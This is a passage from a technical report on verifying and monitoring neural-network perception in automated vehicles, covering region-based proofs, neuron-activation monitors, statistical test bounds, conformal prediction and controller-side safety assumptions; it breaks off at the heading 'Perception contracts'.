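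In practice S is often still too large for a proof, because it has to include the values that pictures of pure noise would produce. Cheng and colleagues replace S with a smaller set, S̃, which only has to contain the values that the training pictures produce. For instance, if a neuron's values during training ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, S̃ allows it that range.

Lemma 2 does not cover S̃, since f(x) may fall outside it for a new picture. The proof therefore assumes that f(x) lies in S̃, and the monitor checks this for each picture. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a property of one part under a stated assumption about the rest and checks that assumption separately. The proof leaves out the early layers, although they do most of the network's computation. If f turns a picture into misleading values that lie inside S̃, neither the proof nor the monitor will reveal the error.

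### An example with two neurons

Suppose that the chosen layer has two neurons with values n₁ and n₂, and that three training pictures produce (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 1.0). The rest of the network computes leftward steering as

y = 2(n₁ − n₂)

The risk condition is that y is 1 or more. All three pictures give y = −0.2, a slight turn to the right.

If n₁ and n₂ may take any value, y has no upper bound, so Lemma 1 gives no proof. The simplest S̃ is a box bounded by the lowest and highest recorded values of each neuron, from 0.1 to 0.9 for n₁ and from 0.2 to 1.0 for n₂. The largest y in this box is 2(0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4, so there is still no proof. The cause is the corner at (0.9, 0.2), which is far from every training picture.

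Engineers can also record the difference n₂ − n₁, which is 0.1 in all three cases. Adding this constraint to S̃ fixes y at −0.2, and the proof succeeds. Suppose a new picture then produces (0.9, 0.3). Each value lies within its own range, but y is 1.2, which is a forbidden output. The monitor warns only if it checks the difference as well as the box, because the difference is now −0.6 instead of 0.1. The monitor therefore has to check exactly the region that the verifier used, since a proof that relies on the difference guarantees nothing in a car that monitors only the box.

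The difference would vary in real training data, and a monitor with no margin would sound an alarm at 0.11. If the engineers allow a margin m on either side of 0.1, the largest possible y becomes 2m − 0.2, and the proof holds as long as m is below 0.6. They can widen the margin up to this limit to avoid false alarms. Without a proof, they would have to choose the margin by trial.

Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments that a plain box was commonly too coarse, and in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. For a layer of 256 neurons, this adds 255 quantities, whereas an octagon tracks 32,640 pairs. But the order of neurons in a layer usually has no meaning, so whether the useful pairs are neighbours is partly luck.

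Another remedy is to use several small boxes instead of one large one. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes monitors that sort the training values into clusters and then draw a box around each cluster. In the example, boxes that extend 0.1 in every direction from each of the three training points would limit y to 0.2 and exclude (0.9, 0.3).

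Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, goes further and draws a box around each training picture's values in a chosen layer. The training program computes the range of outputs that the network can give when each of these values shifts by up to κ, and penalises any part of that range that is too far from the picture's label. Some deviation has to be acceptable, because people who marked the centre of a lane twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide picture often differed by 10 pixels. If the penalty falls to zero for the whole training set, any new picture whose values all lie within κ of a training picture's values gets an output close to that picture's label. This is stronger than ruling out one dangerous output, because it comes close to guaranteeing that the answer is right. But the training picture's label may be wrong for the new picture. If the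 early layers give a bend almost the same values as a straight road, the guarantee ensures that the network treats the bend as straight.

### A second network that recognises the bend

The requirement about steering left applies only to roads that bend right, so the verifier needs that condition in a form it can process. Cheng and colleagues obtain it by training a further network, the input property characterizer. People label each training picture according to whether the road bends right. The characterizer, h, takes the values v at the cut and learns to return 1 for a right-hand bend and 0 otherwise, until it is correct for every training picture. The verifier then searches for values v that satisfy

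v in S̃, h(v) = 1, and g(v) meets the risk condition

All three parts concern the same small set of numbers, so an exact solver can handle them together, and nobody has to define a bend in terms of pixels.

To apply the result to real roads, the team has to assume "perfect generalisation", meaning that a characterizer with no errors on the training pictures has none on any other picture. The proof about how one network generalises therefore depends on an unproven assumption about how another does. Engineers usually want a proof because they doubt that good results on training pictures carry over to new ones, and the same doubt applies to the characterizer.

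Cheng and colleagues consider what happens if the assumption fails. If the characterizer reports a bend on a straight road, the verifier checks more cases than it needs to. The dangerous error is returning 0 when the road does bend right, because the proof then leaves that picture out. If γ is the probability that a picture shows a bend *and* the characterizer misses it, they conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on all the pictures they used to train the characterizer.

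This figure can be misleading. Suppose that 10% of pictures show a right-hand bend and γ is 0.01. Out of 10,000 pictures, 1,000 show a bend, and the characterizer misses 100 of them. The guarantee covers 99% of the pictures but only 90% of the bends. If only 1% of pictures showed a bend, a characterizer that missed every one of them would still have a γ of 0.01, and the guarantee would still cover 99% of the pictures. The share of bends that the characterizer misses, which is γ divided by the frequency of bends, would be a more useful figure. Both figures depend on how often bends occur where the car drives. Using a characterizer therefore reintroduces the probabilities that the proof had avoided, and engineers have to estimate them from samples.

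The characterizer also reads the same layer as the steering output. Suppose that, in the missed bend at the start of this report, the early layers produced the values they normally produce for a straight road. The characterizer would then return 0, the monitor would detect no values outside their usual range, and the network would steer straight out of the lane, even though every component was working as designed. Only information from outside the network could expose the error. Cheng and colleagues list several such checks in their 2023 tutorial, including comparison with other sensors, the laws of motion and consistency from one frame to the next.

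### What the team could prove about Audi's network

The team tried the method on a direct-perception network from Audi that acts as a backup to the main system. The network computes the car's next waypoint and its orientation there. The training images came from one section of the A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. The late layers consisted of ReLUs and a simple rescaling step, so a version of nn-dependability-kit could translate them into a mixed-integer problem.

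Starting from S̃, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network cannot suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in the same situation, which was the error in the missed bend at the start of this report. The proof therefore covers a gross error but not the more likely one, since a network that overlooks a bend would be expected to suggest driving straight on.

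The failed attempt doesn't show that Audi's network would drive straight on. A counterexample here is only a set of values at the cut, and possibly no picture produces them, so an engineer cannot check it by running the whole network. Cheng and colleagues suspect a limitation of the network itself. S̃ may also have been too large, as the box was in the example with two neurons, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. It also doesn't report γ or how often the monitor would have warned, so a reader cannot judge how much of Audi's driving the successful proof covers.

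For some conditions the team did not get as far as a proof. They tried to train a characterizer to recognise vehicles in the adjacent lanes, but it did hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the network having a large input and a small output, which leads it to discard information its output does not require as the data pass through the layers. The waypoint apparently did not depend on vehicles in the next lane, so little information about them remained in the late layers. To find it, engineers would have to cut the network at an earlier layer, where there are more neurons and the proof is harder. The result is still informative, because if the late layers contain nothing about the neighbouring vehicles, the waypoint cannot take them into account and some other part of the car has to.

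### Monitors of on-off patterns

The monitor in nn-dependability-kit, which predates the box, records only whether each neuron in a late ReLU layer is active (1) or not (0), rather than its exact value. A layer of three neurons might produce the pattern 001. After training, engineers run the training pictures through the network again and store, for each class, the patterns of the pictures it classifies correctly. If a new picture's pattern is not stored for the class the network assigns it, the monitor warns that the decision has no support from similar training data.

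The store can be very large, so the kit keeps it in a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-no questions, one for each neuron. Patterns that continue the same way share a path. A lookup needs at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. In practice, such diagrams can handle around 200 neurons. For larger layers, engineers monitor only the neurons that most influence the output.

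A monitor that accepts only exact matches gives many false alarms, so the kit can also accept patterns within a certain Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. At a distance of one, the stored pattern 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. Engineers test gradually larger distances on labelled pictures outside the training set until a warning is a reasonably good sign of an error.

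Cheng and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of them. With exact matching, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the pictures, and the network had misclassified about a tenth of those. With a distance of two, it flagged only 0.6%, of which nearly a third were errors. Each warning is therefore more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor misses about 84% of all errors, compared with 31% under exact matching.

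They also built a monitor for stop signs in a network that recognises German traffic signs. At a distance of three it flagged 4.58% of the pictures, and more than half of those were errors. The published error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 types of sign, so we cannot calculate what share of the errors this monitor caught.

The team stresses that a flagged pattern is always new, because the diagram contains every stored pattern. But the network can still be right when a pattern is new, or wrong when it is familiar. On-off patterns are also less suitable for proofs than ranges, because they place no upper limit on how active a neuron is. In the two-neuron example, all three training pictures have the pattern 11, which is compatible with any amount of leftward steering. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) independently arrived at monitors that use ranges. They wanted to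 detect unfamiliar inputs, whereas Cheng and colleagues needed a region for their proofs.

### False alarms and missed errors

In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues take ten frames per second as a realistic rate for a driving system. At that rate, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of frames raises one every ten seconds on average. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers this many false alarms unacceptable for autonomous driving. He encountered false alarms on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in daylight pushed values out of the recorded range.

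Cheng's remedy uses a verifier's bound computation to build the monitor. For each training picture, the program calculates the range of values that the monitored neurons can take if the picture, or the output of an early layer, changes by up to a chosen amount. The monitor accepts the whole range, so a picture that close to a training picture can never cause a warning. On the race track this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten frames per second, 0.125% is still 45 false alarms an hour, although they would probably come in bursts. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning. The wider range also makes a proof harder, since the verifier has to show that everything in it is safe.

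In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a box monitor on a harder task, using a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. The monitor rejected some of these, amounting to 4.0% of all pictures, and missed the rest, amounting to 16.2%. It also rejected a further 6.6% of all pictures, on which the network was right.

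Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a network to predict whether a detector network has missed a road user in lidar data, based on the detector's internal values. They looked at a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, where the detector missed at least one road user in 15% of frames. The table shows the predictor at two sensitivity settings, alongside rates for the other monitors, which are calculated from the published figures.

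| Monitor | Task | Errors caught | False alarms among correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns, exact match | Handwritten digits | 69% | 6.9% |
| On-off patterns, distance 1 | Handwritten digits | 37% | 1.6% |
| On-off patterns, distance 2 | Handwritten digits | 16% | 0.4% |
| Boxes | Runway detection | 20% | 8.3% |
| TRIM, less sensitive | Missed road users | 50% | 23.9% |
| TRIM, more sensitive | Missed road users | 95% | 75.9% |

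The tasks differ too much to rank the monitors, but none in the table catches most errors without frequent false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues present theirs as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. They also combined the boxes with two other monitors, one for the aircraft's position and attitude and one for simple properties of the picture, such as brightness. The combination caught about half of the errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all pictures.

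A defender of the proof method can reply that its monitor only has to detect when values leave S̃, not errors in general, and that comparing the values with recorded limits does this without fail. While the values stay inside S̃, the proof rules out the forbidden output, whatever other mistakes the network makes. The low detection rates therefore do not undermine the guarantee. False alarms are still a problem, because a car that keeps slowing down or calling on its driver is of little use. The usual way to reduce them is to enlarge the region that the verifier has to prove safe.

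The detection rates are stronger evidence against the assumption that an unfamiliar scene will produce unusual internal values. Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the runway pictures, raising the network's error rate to 82%. The box monitor caught only about 6% of these errors, while the simple check on properties such as brightness rejected every picture. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware range monitor that flagged 13.6% of pictures from an unrelated collection of house numbers and raised false alarms on 1.03% of normal inputs. Its developers do not claim that it reliably detects individual unfamiliar inputs, and recommend it for shifts that persist over many frames.

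Late layers may also be the wrong place to look for errors. In the experiments on missed road users, values from the early and middle layers predicted misses best, and the latest of the three layers tested was the weakest on its own. This fits the explanation that some characterizers did no better than chance because later layers discard information. It also makes it harder for engineers to use one monitor for both proof and error detection, since a proof is easiest near the output, where there are few neurons.

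Range monitors remain in use despite these results. *RangeAD* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies, also gives each neuron an interval, but sets the limits to exclude the most extreme 1% or 0.1% of training values. Such a region would be smaller and easier to prove safe than one containing every training value. It would also exclude some of the training pictures, so the monitor would be certain to raise false alarms.

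### Errors inside the region

A proof over S̃ rules out only the output specified in the risk condition. In the example with two neurons, every picture that passes the difference check gets a steering value of −0.2. If a tight right-hand bend requires −0.9, the car will not turn enough. The proven property still holds because the network has not steered left, and the monitor raises no alarm because the neuron values are within S̃. Dario and colleagues call such failures in-distribution errors, since they occur on inputs like those in the training data. Their box monitor could not exclude these errors, even though it was built only from correct detections.

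Engineers can add further properties, but a perception network can fail in many ways. The 2023 tutorial lists missed objects, detections of objects that are not there, wrong classes and wrong sizes. To rule out missed pedestrians, for example, the verifier would need a characterizer that recognises when a pedestrian is present, which is the same task that the network may be getting wrong. The car cannot make up for this during driving, because it has no correct answer to compare with the output.

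Stricter properties are also harder to prove, as the team found when it moved from "never far left" to "never straight on". The strictest property would be that the output is always correct, but stating it would require a formula for the correct output. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot write a complete specification.

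## The case that only statistics can reach unseen inputs

A verifier can prove that a network never steers left on a right-hand bend, but it cannot prove that the network is right about a picture nobody has labelled. For any finite training set and any picture x outside it, two rules can give every training picture its correct label and still disagree on x, one labelling x a bend and the other a straight road. The network's answer for x is correct under one rule and wrong under the other. The weights and the data are the same under both rules, so no calculation from them alone can settle whether the answer is correct, however much computing power is available.

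Anybody can see that the road in x bends and so reject one of the two rules as absurd, but this takes knowledge about roads that has to come from outside the training set. If engineers can write that knowledge down, a verifier can use it. They might assume that a slight change in brightness never turns a bend into a straight road. The verifier can then prove that the network's answer stays the same under such changes. The answer after a change is correct only if the original answer was correct and the assumption about brightness is true.

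Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, proved a property of this kind for small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. At 133 positions along a main road, they took one clear picture and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two at every strength from zero to full. They used CROWN to bound how far these changes could shift the steering, on average along the road, from the same network's steering in clear conditions. This took a few minutes per case, whereas testing ten strengths at each position would mean 10¹³³ combinations. For a network trained only on clear pictures, the shift at full-strength low sun was 37% of the tolerated amount, but at 60% strength it was 187%. This network left its lane on every lap, yet a check at full strength alone would have passed it.

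Proof can therefore cover inputs that nobody has tested, so "only statistics" is too strong as a claim about every property. It holds up better as a claim about accuracy. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the clear picture provides a reference, not the correct answer. A network that makes the same steering error in clear weather and in fog has a shift of zero, so they had to check the steering in clear weather by driving.

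A statistical bound on accuracy is possible because accuracy is an average over many inputs. The generalisation error G is the probability that the network errs on the next input. The two rules above give different answers for only one picture, x, so their values of G differ by at most the probability that x turns up. A random sample can therefore give a good estimate of G without determining the correct answer for x.

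### The proposal of 2023

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical networks need, and they propose a statistical guarantee instead. Cheng, one of these colleagues, also co-wrote the paper on the region-based method, whose guarantee involves no probabilities.

One of their objections is that verification does not scale. In 2023 they estimated that approximate verification could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use have millions. The 2026 competition has exceeded that figure, at least for some networks and properties. Their other objections do not depend on computing power. Engineers cannot foresee everything in an open environment, and many of the properties they want have no formal specification. Testing does not solve these problems, because tests that exercise more of a network's neurons do not reliably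 find more faults. Tests that resemble real data find more meaningful faults, but cannot show that none are left.

For conventional software, safety engineers sometimes use the notion of "possible perfection", meaning that a program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think this unlikely for a neural network, because failures are too easy to find. A network combined with a runtime monitor has a better chance of being fault-free. A monitor that warns about every input would make the combination perfectly safe but useless, so the practical problem is to design one that accepts most inputs and still supports a guarantee.

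Their suggestion extends the monitors that draw a box around each cluster of recorded neuron values. With each box, engineers also store the class the network predicted, the number of samples inside and whether those predictions were right. If a new input falls into a box of good decisions, the monitor accepts the network's answer, and if it falls into a box of bad decisions, the monitor rejects it. The guarantee they want for the whole has the form

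P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the probability of an error on inputs from the roads where the car drives, ε is the error rate the engineers will tolerate, and δ is the risk that an unlucky sample has made the bound false. Bensalem and colleagues describe how to get one such bound for each box from the samples in it, and another for how reliably the monitor recognises that a future input lies within confirmed boxes. They outline a final guarantee that combines the two levels, but leave its derivation to future work. They concede that this guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never occur, but consider such a proof infeasible in an uncertain environment.

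### How many tests without an error

The simplest way to obtain a bound of this form is to run independent tests and see no errors. If the true error rate is ε or more, the probability of passing n independent tests is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

The engineers want this probability to be no greater than δ, which gives

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, so n is about 3 divided by ε. To show with 95% confidence that a network errs on fewer than one input in a million, engineers need about 3 million independent tests without an error. If one test fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. The number of tests does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible pictures, which is a great advantage over a verifier. The 95% describes the test procedure, which passes a network with an error rate above the limit at most one time in twenty. It is not a 95%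 probability that this particular network is safe.

At ten frames per second, a camera records 3 million frames in 83 hours. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so they are far from independent. If scenes one minute apart count as independent, the test takes 50,000 hours of driving, and someone has to determine the correct answer for every scene. An error rate of one in a million is also not especially strict, since it allows one wrong frame every 28 hours at that frame rate.

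The same formula gives an idea of how many samples the combination missing from the 2023 proposal might need. Suppose the monitor has 100 boxes of good decisions and the engineers want an error rate below one in a thousand in every box, with 95% confidence for all the boxes together. If they divide δ equally among the boxes, each gets 0.0005 and needs about 7,600 fresh samples without an error, or 760,000 in total. Testing the network and monitor together, and counting only the errors that the monitor lets through, would need 3,000 samples to bound the error rate over all inputs at one in a thousand. Boxes therefore need many more samples to bound the overall error rate, but they provide local information that a car could use to slow down when an input falls into a box with few samples.

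### The billions of test kilometres

Engineers can apply the formula to a whole car by counting accidents. Based on 2012 accident statistics, German motorways had one fatal accident per 662 million km. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does better, it would have to drive about 3 × 662 million, or roughly 2 billion km, without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving at 100 km/h day and night would take almost 23 years. The test is shorter where human drivers have fatal accidents more often. On all German roads together, there was one every 210 million km, so the car would have to drive 630 million km.

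A much larger figure, 6.62 billion km, often appears in the literature. Ghalan and colleagues, for example, cite it as the distance needed to demonstrate an improvement on the motorway at the 5% significance level. They do not mention that the calculation behind it, published in 2016, also assumes that the car is about twice as safe as human drivers and has a 50% chance of passing.

The difference matters because even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail a 2 billion km test that allows no fatal accidents. Over that distance, a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have three fatal accidents on average and a 5% chance of having none. A car twice as safe would have 1.5 on average and a 22% chance of passing. A car would have to be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance. Over 6.62 billion km, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average and a car twice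 as safe would have five, and the test can allow up to five. (The distance is rounded, since a strict 5% level with five accidents would require about 10.5 times 662 million km.) So 2 billion km is the shortest distance that could give the evidence, while 6.62 billion km gives a car twice as safe a reasonable chance of producing it.

Either distance was far more than developers could drive before release when these calculations appeared. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Susan Paddock, a statistician at the American research organisation RAND, said that even 10 million miles (16 million km), less than 1% of the shorter distance, would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. Automotive Fleet reported her colleague Nidhi Kalra's conclusion that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", and listed simulation,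 scenario tests and pilot studies among the alternatives. Ten years later, in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) considered the comparison with human drivers unsettled.

Fatal accidents are the hardest to test for because they are so rare. Testing for an event a hundred times as frequent takes a hundredth of the distance. But if the developer then retrains the network, the kilometres already driven strictly count only for the old version, and the new data may have introduced a design fault.

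### Bounds from the training data

Labelled pictures are expensive, so it would help if the training pictures could also serve as the test. The formula above does not allow this. Training chose the weights to fit exactly those pictures, and a large enough network can memorise them all and still fail on new ones. A generalisation bound corrects for this choice. If training picks one network from a finite set H and it makes no errors on n training pictures, then with confidence 1 − δ

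G ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With a million training pictures, the bound on G is therefore 22. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound is correct but uninformative, or "vacuous".

PAC-Bayes bounds improve on this by measuring how much the network had to learn from the data instead of counting every possible network. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before looking at the data, the engineers choose a probability distribution P over the weights. After training they choose another, Q, concentrated around the weights they found. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved away from P. If networks drawn from Q make no training errors, one common version of the bound is

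G ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here G is the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, so the bound applies to a slightly noisy version of the network and not necessarily to the exact weights used in the car.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute a bound of about 16% on the error of a network that sorts handwritten digits into low and high ones. Its error on test pictures was about 3%. The network had more than 400,000 weights, so a bound below 100% was an achievement. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had computed bounds of about 1.4% for handwritten digits and 17% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These lower bounds depend on using part of the data to choose P, so the rest serves much like an ordinary test set.

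These PAC-Bayes bounds are still thousands of times too high to show an error rate of one in a million. Even if KL(Q‖P) were zero, the formula would require about 12 million training pictures without an error to show that rate with 95% confidence, while the test with fresh pictures needs only 3 million. PAC-Bayes can help to explain why large networks generalise, but for a safety case a separate test set gives a stronger bound, which also applies to the actual network.

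### Conformal prediction

In a car, the size of an error is often more useful than a count of errors. A lane estimate that is 5 cm out does no harm, and a controller can allow for it if engineers know a limit. Conformal prediction provides such a limit from recorded errors. Suppose engineers have N errors from earlier runs and expect one more. If all N + 1 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by size. With probability at least 1 − α, it is therefore no larger than the recorded error in place

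k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th. With 19 it is the largest, and with fewer than 19 there is no finite limit at this level.

The frames of one drive depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. A common remedy sets a separate limit for each time step and divides α among the steps. For 100 steps and α = 0.05, each step gets 0.0005 and needs at least 1,999 recorded drives. The limits also become very wide, because each has to cover nearly the worst error on record.

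*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides α among regions of the vehicle's state, such as its position or speed, instead of among time steps. The paper's reasoning is that errors often depend on where the vehicle is and how it is moving. For example, camera images blur at high speed, and lidar beams reflect badly at certain angles. For each region, the method takes the largest perception error from each recorded drive and uses conformal prediction to turn these errors into one limit. If the shares of α add up to 5%, all the limits hold at once for at least 95% of new drives. With seven regions and equal shares, this requires at least 139 recorded drives. If too few drives pass through a region, its limit is infinite.

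A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, chooses the boundaries between regions and the share of α for each. It tends to set tight limits in regions that the vehicle visits often and early in the drive, because an early error has more time to grow. Geng and colleagues then compute every state the vehicle can reach if the perception error stays within the limits. This requires a model of how the vehicle moves and a known controller, but no model of the camera or proof about the perception network. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the vehicle stays safe with probability at least 1 − α.

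They tested this on two systems. One was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak simulated car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's state from images and another controls the car. The team divided the states into regions along one dimension. The other system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a network to interpret lidar and an ordinary feedback controller to drive. For this car, the team used two-dimensional regions. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose limits vary over time. Smaller sets make the analysis more useful because a very large set may include a crash that the car could never reach. However, driving a model car on a known course is much simpler than driving on a motorway.

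The number of recorded drives also becomes a problem at the level of safety that road traffic requires. If a trip is 20 km long, German motorway traffic has a fatal accident about once in 33 million trips. To bound failures at that rate, conformal prediction would need at least 33 million recorded trips, which again comes to 662 million km. (The factor of 3 is missing because α averages over the luck of the recording as well as of the new trip.)

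### When the roads differ from the test

All of these bounds assume that future scenes come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, but it also fails if the recorded drives all took place in summer and the next is in winter. Geng and colleagues also need recordings made with the same controller, since a different one would take the car into different states.

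The effect can be large. Suppose a network is tested on 3 million pictures without an error, and one picture in 10,000 shows snow. The bound on the error rate is one in a million for all pictures together, but 1% for snow alone, because only 300 pictures showed it. The first bound still holds for the original roads, but if the car moves to a region where one picture in ten shows snow, the bound on its overall error rate rises to at least 0.1%, a thousand times higher.

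One reply is to recalculate the result for the new roads. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, divide the possible conditions into regions r and estimate the probability of success in operation as

D = Σ p(r) · s(r)

Here s(r) is the share of successful tests in region r, and p(r) is the probability of that region in operation. Their example is a perception network tested in Palo Alto that will operate in Seattle, where weather records could supply p(r) without any new pictures.

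O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. In 100,000 random tests, the arm succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. All the collisions happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, out of a maximum of 50. If goals in operation are always between 30 and 50 inches away and nothing else changes, the predicted collision rate rises to 13.7%, while for goals up to 30 inches away it is zero. They report that such predictions were accurate even for conditions very different from the tests.

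Three numbers fully describe the robot's situation: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. A road scene can't be described so completely, because countless different pictures fit the description "a tree in the rain". O'Brien and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They also assume that engineers know how often each condition occurs and have tested every region at least once. In the example with snow, recalculation would show that the bound is weak but would not improve it.

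Another option is to test every combination of conditions separately, so that the bound holds however often each one occurs. For the toy domain with its 72 combinations, showing an error rate below one in a million for all of them at once takes about 7.3 million tests per combination, or 524 million in total. A realistic list of 40 conditions has far too many combinations to test this way. Even in the toy domain, the bound holds only if the test pictures for each combination resemble those on the road.

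Bensalem and colleagues rely on data from operation instead. They propose monitoring the whole system as well as the network, and using recordings from the road to estimate reliability and improve the network. This brings the tested distribution closer to the real one. But a car has to encounter a new condition before anyone can record it, and until then protection depends on the monitor detecting that the condition is new. The box monitor mostly failed to do this with the noisy runway pictures.

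## The case for proving the vehicle safe around the network

A perception network's errors cause harm only through how the rest of the vehicle responds. If a network reports that a lorry is 60 m away when it is 20 m away, but the car is already braking hard, the error makes no difference. Some researchers therefore work out which perception errors the vehicle can tolerate, instead of trying to prove that the network generalises. They do this by analysing the controller, brakes and steering, which engineers can describe with equations.

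The analysis can also include the network if it is simple enough. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) proved that a simulated car steered by a network stays near a given path. Their proof uses a function of the car's state that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling wherever it equals zero, so the car can never get from a starting state to an unsafe one. This worked for a network with a thousand neurons, but its only inputs were the car's distance from the path and its angle to the path. The same proof for a network that reads camera pictures would need equations for how a road scene turns into pixels.

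### A car that tolerates an error of 5 m

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. It covers 15 m in the half second it takes to react, and then brakes at 6 m/s², which takes another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m. It has to begin this manoeuvre at least 90 m from the lorry. A network estimates the true distance d as d̂, and the controller brakes whenever d̂ is 95 m or less. Suppose also that the estimate is never more than 5 m too long:

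d̂ ≤ d + 5

When the lorry is 90 m away, the estimate is at most 95 m, so the controller brakes. The estimate stays below 95 m as the car gets closer, which keeps the brakes on until the car stops.

Engineers still have to show that the bound holds in every scene with an obstacle ahead, including those where the network misses the obstacle, since a miss is equivalent to estimating an infinite distance. But they no longer have to show that the network can tell a lorry from a bus, or that it never underestimates a distance. An underestimate makes the car brake too early, which is a nuisance and sometimes endangers the traffic behind, but does not cause a collision with the obstacle ahead.

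A weaker condition than the full bound is enough for safety. The estimate d̂ must be at most 95 m whenever the true distance d is at most 90 m, so an estimate of 300 m for a lorry 200 m away is harmless. The weakest condition that still guarantees safety would also depend on speed, because a car that has already slowed down can tolerate larger errors.

### Deriving the weakest condition

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute such a condition automatically. They split the system into two parts, the controller with the vehicle's motion and the camera with the perception network. They analyse only the first part, which they describe as a finite set of states with transitions between them.

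They first check that the vehicle is safe if every estimate is correct. If it isn't, the fault is in the controller. Then they let the estimates take any value, mark the unsafe states, and work backwards to find the estimates that lead to them. Removing those estimates leaves the weakest assumption, which describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the vehicle safe. A camera and network satisfy it if and only if the complete system is safe. The calculation uses no pictures or information about the network, so the result holds for any network in any weather.

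Their case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it. The coarsest model divides distance into three bands (left, centre and right, with the centre band reaching 2.7 m to either side) and heading into three (left, straight and right). The network can therefore give nine estimates, but the controller has only three commands: turn left, turn right and go straight.

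The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and at this point any estimate is safe. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is heading left, the controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right-hand band, heading right. Only a left turn is then safe, because any other command would take the aircraft off the taxiway or past the 35° limit. Three of the nine estimates produce a left turn. One of them, "centre, heading right", is wrong about the position but still acceptable, because the controller still turns left.

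The resulting monitor has seven states, whereas the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 distance bands instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation takes 82 seconds. The monitor receives only the network's estimates, but it can detect dangerous ones because each command moves the modelled aircraft in exactly one way, so the sequence of commands reveals where the aircraft is. In the three-band version, the monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of band and heading that the aircraft can reach. A real aircraft also drifts in the wind. Engineers could include this drift in the model, but the commands would then indicate the position less precisely, and the monitor would have to reject more estimates.

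If the true position is known, as it is for labelled pictures, the same analysis gives a list of acceptable estimates for each position. Engineers can test the network against this list, which is an easier target than exact accuracy. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such lists to help define requirements for the network.

The monitor would not help in the braking example. The lorry can come into view at any distance, so the car's past commands can't be used to infer where the lorry is. A monitor that received only the estimates would have to reject every value above 95 m, so the car would always be braking. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that a condition on estimates alone is stricter than one that includes the true state, and that sometimes no sequence of estimates satisfies the stricter condition.

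### Perception contracts

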